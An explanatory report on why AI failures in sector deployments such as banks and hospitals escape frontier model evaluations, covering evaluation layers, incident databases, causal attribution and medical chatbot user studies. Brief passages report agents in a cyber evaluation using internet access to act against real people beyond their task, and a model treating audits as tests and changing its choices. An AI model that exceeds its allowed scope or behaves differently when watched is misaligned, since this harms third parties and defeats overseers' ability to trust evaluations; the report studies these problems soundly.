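# AI failures that appear only in sector deployment and escape frontier model evaluation

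## What do frontier model evaluations test, and what do they leave out?

Frontier model evaluations test the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers run them, as do central evaluators, which test models on behalf of a whole country or market. One central evaluator is the UK's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the government's science and technology department. Most of this testing happens around a model's release and outside any particular workplace. Some failures arise only when a hospital, bank or law firm uses the model with its own records, software, staff and customers. Whether the tests could have caught these failures depends on what they examine, which is usually much less than the system people end up using.

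### From base model to deployed system

A base model is the trained AI model as its developer supplies it, before anyone builds it into a product or workflow. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, a guide to testing, similarly describes a base system as one with no predetermined application or deployment context. Some researchers use "base model" only for an earlier stage, before the developer has tuned the model for particular purposes.

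A test result applies to a model in a particular configuration, so a reader has to check which one was tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company's two newest products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

A deployed system is the model together with its instructions, data feeds, software, staff and procedures in one real setting. The organisation that uses it is the deployer. Suppose a bank wants an assistant in its app to answer customers' questions. It starts with a general model that writes well and has learned a lot about banking, but has no information about this bank's accounts. The bank writes instructions to discuss only its own products and pass complaints to a person, and the model receives these before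 every conversation. The bank also supplies documents such as account terms, fee tables and opening hours. A search program finds passages that seem relevant to the customer's question and gives them to the model with the question. Software connections let the assistant look up a balance or block a stolen card. Staff take over difficult conversations and are supposed to keep the documents current. The customers using the assistant leave out facts, misread answers and act on what they read.

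Mistakes could still happen in deployment with a model that scores full marks on every test question about savings accounts. Suppose a customer asks what it will cost to withdraw early from a fixed-term account. If the fee table is last year's, the model can read it correctly and still give the wrong figure. If the look-up returns the account of another customer with the same name, the model will calculate the charge correctly for the wrong account. The customer may forget to mention that the account holder has died, which changes the rules, or the employee who takes over may rely on the assistant's summary and never open the file.

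Engineers call the software around a model a harness or a scaffold. This software matters enough that the Bank of England's *Frontier AI* pages include an article on designing harnesses for cyber defence. Evaluators also build scaffolds, but they build them for testing, and bank customers don't rely on them.

### What the tests hold fixed and what they measure

Knowledge and skill benchmarks are the cheapest tests to run in bulk. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking them. The model picks from several answers or writes its own, and a program, often another language model, marks the answers. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), ten governments and blocs with AI institutes say the scoring criteria and graders should stay the same in every comparison. Testers may, however, adjust the prompts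 to suit a model when they want to learn what it is capable of, using perhaps 70 to 80% of the questions for that tuning and reporting results only on the rest.

That is a sensible way to measure ability, since a badly worded prompt can hide it, but the score may then reflect the best conditions the testers could find. The scoring rule can make the score even less representative of ordinary use. Under a common rule called pass@k, a question counts as solved if any one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model has an independent chance *p* of getting a question right each time, its expected score on that question is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at one half and five attempts, the expected score is about 97%, while the bank's customer, who asks only once, has a 50% chance of getting a right answer.

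A model may also have seen a benchmark's questions during training. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new programme in which NIST, the US standards agency, tests models on data they cannot have seen. Hiding the questions makes a score more reliable, but it doesn't make the questions more like those a model would face at a particular bank.

Tests for dangerous capabilities have a narrower purpose. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defines them as procedures for finding out whether a model could increase risks to public safety and security. Its examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. Testers set the task and the standard of success, then try to get the best performance they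 can from the model. The AI Security Institute's checklist for its staff includes trying every prompting technique that might improve performance. In one common format, the model must break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden "flag", so scoring is automatic. The result is an estimate of the best the model can do, usually compared with the performance of people or earlier models.

The conclusions are as specific as the tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for the slightly older Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Laboratory regulators and security services can use these findings. A bank deciding whether to let the assistant quote withdrawal charges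 learns very little from them, because the limit of a model's ability on hard tasks does not show how often it makes mistakes on easy ones.

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, mostly targets a model's safeguards. Testers choose something the model should not help with and try different ways to get it, measuring how often they succeed or how much effort it takes. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the institute's first year, describes two styles of expert probing. Some experts worked through the known steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime. Others started from a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and explored how far the model would take them. The work is slow, and the experts usually tried each scenario only once.

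Safeguards can also fail by blocking people who mean no harm. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity way around Fable 5.1's safeguards, but also said that it had chosen a wide safety margin and that its filters would continue to block some harmless requests. The company tracks these false alarms, but only a bank can find out how much they hinder its own security team, because that depends on what the team asks.

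The tests that come closest to real use place the model in a simulated task. Testers build a setting, such as an office with email, files and tools, hold it constant while the model works, and record what the model does when it has some freedom. Researchers call these propensity evaluations because they measure how a model tends to behave, including its tendencies toward flattery, deception and bias, whereas capability evaluations measure what it can do. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's latest system card, suggests how far this work has grown. Its contents list has headings for safety in agentic use (where the model takes actions over many steps), influence campaigns, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read.

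Prompt injection is relevant to the bank, whose assistant reads whatever customers send it. But a simulated scenario has to be convincing, and models increasingly treat such scenarios as tests. Anthropic scored the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the post, cheema says Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changes behaviour. If that is right, nobody can simply correct the results for it.

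Making tests more realistic can also make them more dangerous. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people, which went beyond their task. The testers had given them that access to match what an attacker would have. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. These precautions were sound, but they also make the test less like a workplace, where live connections to other systems are the reason for using an agent.

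Evaluators acknowledge that their tests differ from real use. The AI Security Institute wrote in an early account that automated testing "does not mirror real world usage" and that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ask for external validity, meaning that test results should carry over to real conditions. For a customer-facing application, for example, they say the prompts, style of interaction and task difficulty should approximate actual use. An evaluator can do that for a single application, but a general model has thousands of possible applications, most of which do not exist when it is tested before release.

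### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses terms from safety engineering to describe what model evaluations leave out. Safety engineers once examined each part of a process separately and treated the sum of the results as the safety of the whole. This method suited hazardous materials in confined processes, but it works badly where software and people interact freely, because their interaction can cause an accident even when every part works as its designers intended.

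They therefore divide evaluation into three layers, each covering more of the context than the last. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical components: outputs, training data, and filters. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system, including whether it works at the point of use, for whom, and whether they come to rely on it too much. The systemic impact layer covers the larger structures around the system, such as the economy or public trust in the media, and includes local effects such as changes in the way a clinic provides care.

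For the bank, a capability test would check whether the model calculates the early-withdrawal charge correctly from a given fee table. A human interaction test would recruit customers to use the assistant and check whether they understood correctly and whether people writing in a second language did worse. A systemic test might measure how complaints change when the call centre shrinks. The layers overlap, and Weidinger and colleagues say that evaluators can work on all of them at once. They call capability testing critical but insufficient, because whether a capability leads to harm depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and in what circumstances.

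Google DeepMind (2023) collected the safety evaluations that researchers had applied to generative AI by October 2023 and classified 85.6% of them as testing the capability layer, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. A follow-up, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), reviewed more than 200 evaluations published up to mid-December 2023, found the same pattern and named it the "context gap".

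These counts are now three years old. They cover only published methods, and the follow-up covers only those published in English. They also count a test that every laboratory runs the same as one that a single team tried once. More recent papers support the same conclusion but don't provide new counts. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, call the current range of tests insufficient for understanding performance in real deployments. *Safe for Whom* (2025) says most safety evaluations still examine isolated prompts and responses. It is safe to conclude that most tests are at the capability layer, but the exact share today is unknown.

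Central evaluators do some studies with human participants. The AI Security Institute has run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, and its early priorities included whether AI advice is safe and beneficial. It also uses human uplift studies, which compare people using an AI model with people using only existing tools such as internet search. Uplift studies of misuse test whether the model would help someone with bad intentions get further. Finding out whether a well-meaning customer gets the right answer requires a separate kind of study, which medical researchers have begun to run.

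### Why central evaluators concentrate on severe risks

There are good reasons for the deliberate emphasis on weapons, hacking and loss of control. In its early account, the AI Security Institute said it chose the risks with the greatest potential for harm and the areas where government has special expertise, above all national security. Working out how a model might help with a biological attack can require secret information that no bank or hospital holds. A dangerous capability is also present wherever the model is used, so one central test can serve everyone, whereas a test of one bank's assistant serves only that bank. Some errors in sector deployment can also be corrected afterwards, for example by refunding a wrong withdrawal charge.

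Testing time is also limited. The AI Security Institute's pilot scheme started with automated tests that took a few days, and moved on to one or two weeks of manual work, or several weeks of expert probing, only where the early results were concerning. More recently, the institute's focus has been moving further from the workplace. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it warns that risks now emerge during development, before there is a product to deploy. The institute also depends on developers' goodwill for access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

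The other obstacle is the range of uses. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that frontier AI differs from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes. No institute could test them all. The AI Security Institute said it also chose its subjects to avoid duplicating work done elsewhere. That reason applies to everyday failures in banks and hospitals only if someone else is testing for them.

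Besides the deployers themselves, the obvious candidates for finding failures that frontier model evaluations miss are sector regulators, which each oversee one field, such as medicines, banking, energy or legal practice. The Bank of England, for instance, supervises banks and insurers. Sector regulators oversaw institutions long before those institutions had AI models, and their powers over the technology vary widely. But a banking supervisor can ask about fee tables, complaint records and staff procedures, which a central evaluator would not normally see.

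## How can a failure be traced to the deployment and not to the model?

When a bank's assistant quotes a customer the wrong withdrawal charge, the customer can't tell whether the model miscalculated or the search program gave it last year's fee table. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a study of AI failures that set off no alarm, describes several faults that all look like a model giving a wrong answer but need different repairs. The reference documents may be out of date, the supplier may have changed the model without notice, or nobody may have checked an invented answer before acting on it.

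### Changing one thing at a time

Testers can separate the causes by keeping the model fixed and changing the deployment. They might correct the fee table, repair the account look-up, or have a trained employee type the question instead of the customer. If the failure disappears, the deployment contributed to it. They then restore the original deployment and swap in a different model. If the failure disappears again, the model contributed too.

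Testing a change to only the deployment or only the model can mislead. Suppose the charge comes out right once the bank corrects the fee table. The model seems not to be at fault, but another model might have flagged the table's old date to the customer. In that case the failure required both an outdated table and a model that didn't flag the date, so fixing either would have prevented it. If the table is out of date and the model also gets the arithmetic wrong, testers will see an improvement only when they fix both.

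Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so testers should run each version many times and compare failure rates. If the assistant is wrong 30 times in 100 with the old table and 4 times in 100 with the new one, the old table contributed to most of the errors, and the remaining four need another explanation.

The answer also depends on what replaces the model or the bank's procedure in the test. Almost any failure would look like the model's fault if the replacement were an imaginary model that catches every bad input, or like the bank's fault if it were an imaginary bank where an expert checks every reply. A fair replacement is a model the bank could have bought or a procedure it could have afforded. Even a fair test identifies causes without settling blame, which may also depend on whether the supplier gave the bank instructions and whether the bank followed them.

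Many real failures have causes in both the model and the deployment. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, looked at court cases in which someone had presented false information from an AI system. They judged that the harm required both the system making up the material and the user failing to verify it. In a 2025 case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, call the model's error ordinary and attribute the severity of the outcome to the school's procedure, which had no step for a person to confirm the alarm before an armed response.

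### Four kinds of deployment failure

When the deployment contributes to a failure, the problem may lie in the setting, the connections, the users or the number of deployments. The examples below are invented.

| Kind | Where it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context failure | The setting differs from the one in which the system was built or tested | A children's ward uses a triage model built on adults' records, and it rates feverish toddlers as low risk |
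| Integration failure | The model meets other software, data, equipment or procedures | A records system sends a patient's weight in pounds, and the model calculates a dose as if it were in kilograms |
| Interaction failure | The system and its users exchange too little information, or the users trust it without checking | A tenant asks a chatbot how to fight an eviction and doesn't mention that the deadline was yesterday |
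| Systemic failure | Many deployments act at once or share the same fault | Forty funds use one model to read the news, and all of them sell the same bond within a minute |

These kinds of failure can overlap. The wrong dose starts as an integration failure, and a nurse who gives it without checking it adds an interaction failure. Systemic failures need a different version of the test, because each fund's sale may be sensible on its own. Testers would have to vary how many funds use the model, or how much the funds' models differ.

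### A context failure in numbers

A context failure can occur even when a model performs exactly as its developer measured. Suppose a developer builds a detector for a disease. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning that it raises an alarm for 90% of people who have the disease. Its specificity is 95%, meaning that it raises a false alarm for 5% of people who don't. The developer tests it at a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease. A screening programme then uses it on the general public, where 1% do. The table compares 10,000 people in each place.

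| | Clinic (20% have the disease) | Screening (1% have the disease) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms (90% of them) | 1,800 | 90 |
| People without the disease | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms (5% of them) | 400 | 495 |
| All alarms | 2,200 | 585 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1,800 / 2,200 = 82% | 90 / 585 = 15% |

If *p* is the share of people who have the disease, the general formula for the share of correct alarms is:

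sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

For the clinic this gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), and for the screening programme 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495).

The detector is the same in both places, so the change of setting caused the drop from 82% to 15%. A better model would also have helped. For 82% of its alarms to be correct in screening, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%. If no developer can build that, the programme can change the deployment by confirming each alarm with a second test that has a lower false alarm rate. The developer's figures were accurate, but nobody could have calculated the 15% without knowing how common the disease was among the people screened.

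This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Here only the share of people with the disease has changed. In practice, sensitivity and specificity may change too, for example if the people who come for screening have milder disease that is harder to detect.

### Which failures escaped a frontier evaluation?

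A detector like this would usually be a narrow system built for one task, as are many hospital risk scores and electricity demand forecasts. Many of these systems are older than frontier model evaluation and never underwent it. Their failures are good evidence about mechanisms, such as how a changed setting or a broken connection leads to harm, but only deployments built on an evaluated frontier model can show how often failures get past frontier evaluations.

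*Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two AI tools in public education in the Philippines, though the case provides no evidence about frontier models. One tool estimated young children's body measurements from photographs, and the other analysed recordings of children reading aloud. Both worked well enough to pilot, but neither had reached a broad rollout. Early development of the photograph tool took about two months. Extending data collection to more schools took over six months more, largely because the team had to negotiate approval and access at each site. The team also needed more representative data and staff to whom schools could refer children, so the model's readiness was hard to separate from the institution's.

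Published collections often mix failures involving frontier models with failures of other software. Bajaj's cases include invented court citations from ChatGPT and the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999. Many records don't identify the model closely enough to sort them. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors they can accept an incident when the exact model is unknown, and warn researchers that a product may change substantially while keeping its name. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures, links each incident to the provider and deployer of the AI system. Its main analysis leaves out the supplier of any general-purpose model inside the system, although including those suppliers didn't change the results.

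### What the incident databases collect and miss

The AI Incident Database is a public archive. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide which ones describe an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in it. The database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors seem to submit stories they happen to come across.

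Editors ask a "but-for" question: would this harm probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system? This resembles the test above but treats the system as a whole, which Atherton and McGregor say can include interfaces, data, operators and workflows. An entry therefore records an allegation that an AI system played a part, without specifying whether the model or the deployment was at fault. The editors don't rule on whether the allegation is true.

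The database's entry rules also make deployment causes look more common than they would among all model errors. Editors normally leave out errors that stay inside testing or private drafts, and cases where a built-in safeguard worked as designed. If a lawyer catches an invented citation before filing, there is normally no incident to record. Almost every model error in the database is therefore one that the deployment failed to stop.

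The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, runs a more automated monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated news. The monitor collects articles about an event for about four days, and a later article is likely to become a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. They note that coverage of one event can continue for months or years, so the monitor may count some incidents several times. It also picks up articles about general patterns.

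Databases miss far more cases than they count twice. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages a harm must pass through to reach a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definitions. Losses compound across the stages, so if half of all cases got through each one, only one in 64 would reach the database.

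Quiet deployment failures are especially likely to go unrecorded. A chatbot's shocking reply can go viral, but a wrong withdrawal charge looks like a clerical error, and the bank has little reason to publicise it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that submissions to the AI Incident Database come almost entirely from English-language media. For the same reasons, the small number of energy entries can't show that AI in energy is safe.

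These databases also can't be used to calculate a failure rate. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) explains that the total number of deployed systems is unknown. A rising count of entries may reflect more harm per use, more use or more press interest. The number of cases per entry also varies. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, with one case each. The 12 entries for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some described large groups of users.

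Official records can have similar gaps. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about AI medical devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. These devices are mostly narrow systems. Much of the data in the reports was missing or vague, and there was nothing about the size or representativeness of the devices' training data. Without that information, investigators can't tell whether a device failed because its patients differed from those in its training data.

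### What studies of causes have found

Several studies that sorted AI incidents by cause found more causes outside the model than inside it. Li and colleagues took 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar public repository. Two researchers labelled the incidents, assigning more than one cause where needed, and resolved disagreements by discussion. They found causes related to use in 301 incidents, to development and evaluation in 118, to design in 112 and to release in 9.

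The large figure for use is weak evidence about hospitals and banks, however, because it includes 198 incidents of malicious use, such as fraud with faked voices. The category closest to a sector deployment failure is improper use, in which someone relies on AI for professional work without properly reviewing the output, and it applied to only 23 incidents.

Jiao and colleagues labelled 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD monitor, and assigned each a single primary cause. They attributed 779 to human, organisational and contextual failures, 297 to misuse, 196 to the model or other technical faults, and 59 to privacy and data handling. The two labellers agreed only moderately on causes before discussing their differences (0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), so Jiao and colleagues treat these results as provisional.

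The balance between model and deployment failures also depends on how one category is classified. Jiao and colleagues placed the largest single cause, "violation of contextual norms" (398 incidents), on the deployment side. In one such incident, Snap's chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A model that reliably adjusted to the user's age might have prevented that, so the model may have contributed too. Moving the whole category to the model side would be too crude, but it would put 594 incidents there and leave 381 on the deployment side. Recording only one cause per incident can also hide the deployment's contribution. Jiao and colleagues recorded the school weapons detector as a technical failure, although they attributed the severity to the school's procedure.

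Bajaj sorted 36 public incidents alone, and a second person independently labelled 20 of them and agreed with Bajaj on all 20. Thirteen of the 36 were failures of safety and compliance, 10 of integration, 5 of evaluation, 4 of infrastructure and 4 of "model drift", meaning unannounced changes in a model's output. Both labellers classified invented legal citations by their consequence, so they put them under safety and compliance even though the model had made them up. Li and colleagues recorded the same kind of case under both the model and the user.

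Engineering records contain more detail. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) uses 150 incidents with documented root causes, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. Two researchers traced 38 to retrieving information, 31 to generating the answer, 29 to connected tools and 28 to the software coordinating the steps. This is evidence that connections fail in many places, but the study included only systems with at least two interacting AI components, so it can't show how common integration failures are in general. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of the services that run models, reviewers also had to choose one cause per incident. When there were several, they chose the one that appeared first in the summary.

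All these studies classify written accounts after the event. To run the test properly, investigators would need the exact model version, the user's input, the documents the search program retrieved and a record of what staff did next. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data like this about their own systems, while the public databases rely on news. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked companies to send authorities the chain of events and a root-cause analysis after a serious incident, but the authorities have no duty to publish what they receive.

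## Why do people using a medical chatbot do worse than the chatbot alone?

Researchers can find out what users contribute to a failure by giving a model the same case twice, once directly and once through a person. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for medical advice from large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. When the models read the whole case, they nearly always named a condition that could explain it. People who consulted the same models did so about a third of the time, less often than people who relied on a search engine or their own knowledge.

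### The experiment

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action in each. The options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors read the scenarios without knowing the intended answers and listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Bean and colleagues combined these lists into an answer key. The University of Oxford press release *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* gives the examples of a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Each scenario also contained details about the patient's life and medical history that didn't matter, so participants had to work out what was worth mentioning.

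Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults and randomly assigned them to four groups, each made up to resemble the UK population. Participants were asked to imagine having the symptoms at home. Three groups each used one model: GPT-4o, chosen because it has many users; Llama 3, whose open weights make it a likely basis for specialised medical tools; and Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. These participants could send as many messages as they liked and didn't know which model they had. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group.

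Participants chose one of the five courses of action and listed every condition they thought relevant. The course of action counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice. The list counted as correct if any condition on it appeared in the answer key, allowing for misspellings. That rule could reward people for listing many guesses, but participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

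Bean and colleagues then gave each model the full text of the scenarios and the same two questions, 60 times per scenario. They had preregistered the human study and added these model-only tests later to help explain the results.

### Where the right answers disappeared

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
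| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario, but in about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. About 26 percentage points of the drop occurred before the model replied, and at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

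Bean and colleagues take the drop in the models' performance as a sign that the models didn't get necessary information from participants. That is probably the main reason, but the questions also differed. The researchers asked the models directly for relevant conditions, whereas participants could ask anything. Several participants mostly asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which a model can answer without offering a diagnosis.

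The larger loss came after the models had replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones than if they had picked at random. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition slightly more often than the other two models, but its users did not list more relevant conditions.

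The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, about 47% of the control group's answers would be right. The control group was also more likely to name conditions that the doctors had marked as serious.

### What the transcripts showed

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

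The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing information. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed on the surface of the brain. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. In two conversations the model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others its first answer was correct, but it added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail. In one conversation the model gave both part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number, though the study took place in the UK.

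Some participants noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it. Others had little basis for judging the chatbot's answers. One participant explained a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but a chatbot's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on 112 written cases and found that they rated their confidence as high in all 23 emergencies that they judged to be less urgent.

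Most failures to name a condition disappear when the model gets the full scenario directly instead of through a participant, so the exchange between person and model clearly contributed. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important, as Bean and colleagues point out, and it would be wrong to call this user error. A model that asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation might have prevented many of these failures with the same users.

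### Choosing where to go for care

Given the full scenario, GPT-4o chose the correct level of care in 64.7% of cases, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%, an average of 56.3%. Participants using the models chose correctly in less than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. All four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had. Across all four groups, 43.0% of choices were correct, well above the 20% expected from random guessing.

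The models themselves were responsible for much more of the error in choosing a level of care than in naming conditions. Even when given every detail, they chose the wrong level of care 44% of the time. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users was not statistically significant. The evidence for an interaction failure is therefore strong for naming conditions but weaker for choosing care. The choice of care may well matter more to a patient, because someone who goes to the emergency department with the wrong diagnosis in mind will still see a doctor.

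The participants were not patients and had no pain or fear to deal with. The conditions were also common, so people may have recognised the symptoms without help. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October of that year. OpenAI objected that the models were old, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), and said it had since corrected some of the problems. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but didn't know whether their users would benefit, which user studies would need to test. They also cite research in which AI assistance barely helped doctors, so medical training may not be enough to close the gap.

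### Would ordinary tests have predicted this?

Bean and colleagues checked two kinds of test that developers commonly use before releasing a medical model. One was MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with the results of people who had used that model. The model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and for choosing care in 26. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Exam scores were also largely unrelated to users' results, so developers could not reliably use them to predict how well users would do.

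The other test replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which was given a scenario and told to act as a patient without medical knowledge and answer the two questions with another model's help. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, considerably better than people did.

The simulated patients' results were also much less varied. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patients chose the right care either in all ten attempts or in none. Bean and colleagues fitted a line to see how well the simulated scores predicted the human ones. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point difference between scenarios in the simulation went with a ten-point difference among people. The slopes for choice of care were between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model, and those for naming conditions were close to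 zero or slightly negative. A developer who relied on either test would not have known which scenarios would go badly. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, argued in the University of Oxford's press release that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing how well it sorted cases by urgency (triage). In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), they reported that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of emergencies.

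Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 cases in 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier such as lack of insurance, and whether the message included a remark such as a friend's reassurance that it was nothing serious. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department immediately. Three doctors independently set the correct answers, with high agreement, and for half the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

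In the cases with only one correct answer, ChatGPT Health was much more accurate in the middle of the scale than at the ends. It was right in 93.0% of responses to B cases and 76.9% of responses to C cases, but in only 35.2% for A cases and 48.4% for D cases. Its errors at the low end (A) would mostly have sent people to a doctor unnecessarily. At the high end (D), it answered C in 33 of 64 responses.

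Those 64 responses came from four cases covering just two illnesses. One was asthma, in a man who was still wheezing after using his inhaler four times. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot's explanations mentioned a warning sign in the man's blood gases but described his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

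One of the journal's referees had already expressed concern about the small number of emergencies in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), according to the published reviews. The referee also said that the prompts didn't resemble what a patient would write, and that testing a case 16 times adds little if the variations hardly change the answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was small, but replied that the errors were unambiguous and potentially harmful. They also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses.

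Adding those responses to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 51.6% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses real emergencies, because both depend on how many cases of each kind the testers happened to include. Rates also vary with the choice of cases and models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used respiratory scenarios and found under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1.

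Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, challenged the result on different grounds. The original prompt told the chatbot to rely only on the information in the message, to answer with a single letter, and to choose even if it would normally ask a question. The researchers ran the basic variant of each of the 60 cases through six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also had a language model rewrite the cases in a patient's words without adding or removing facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites. When the models could answer freely, two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, converted each answer's main recommendation into a letter.

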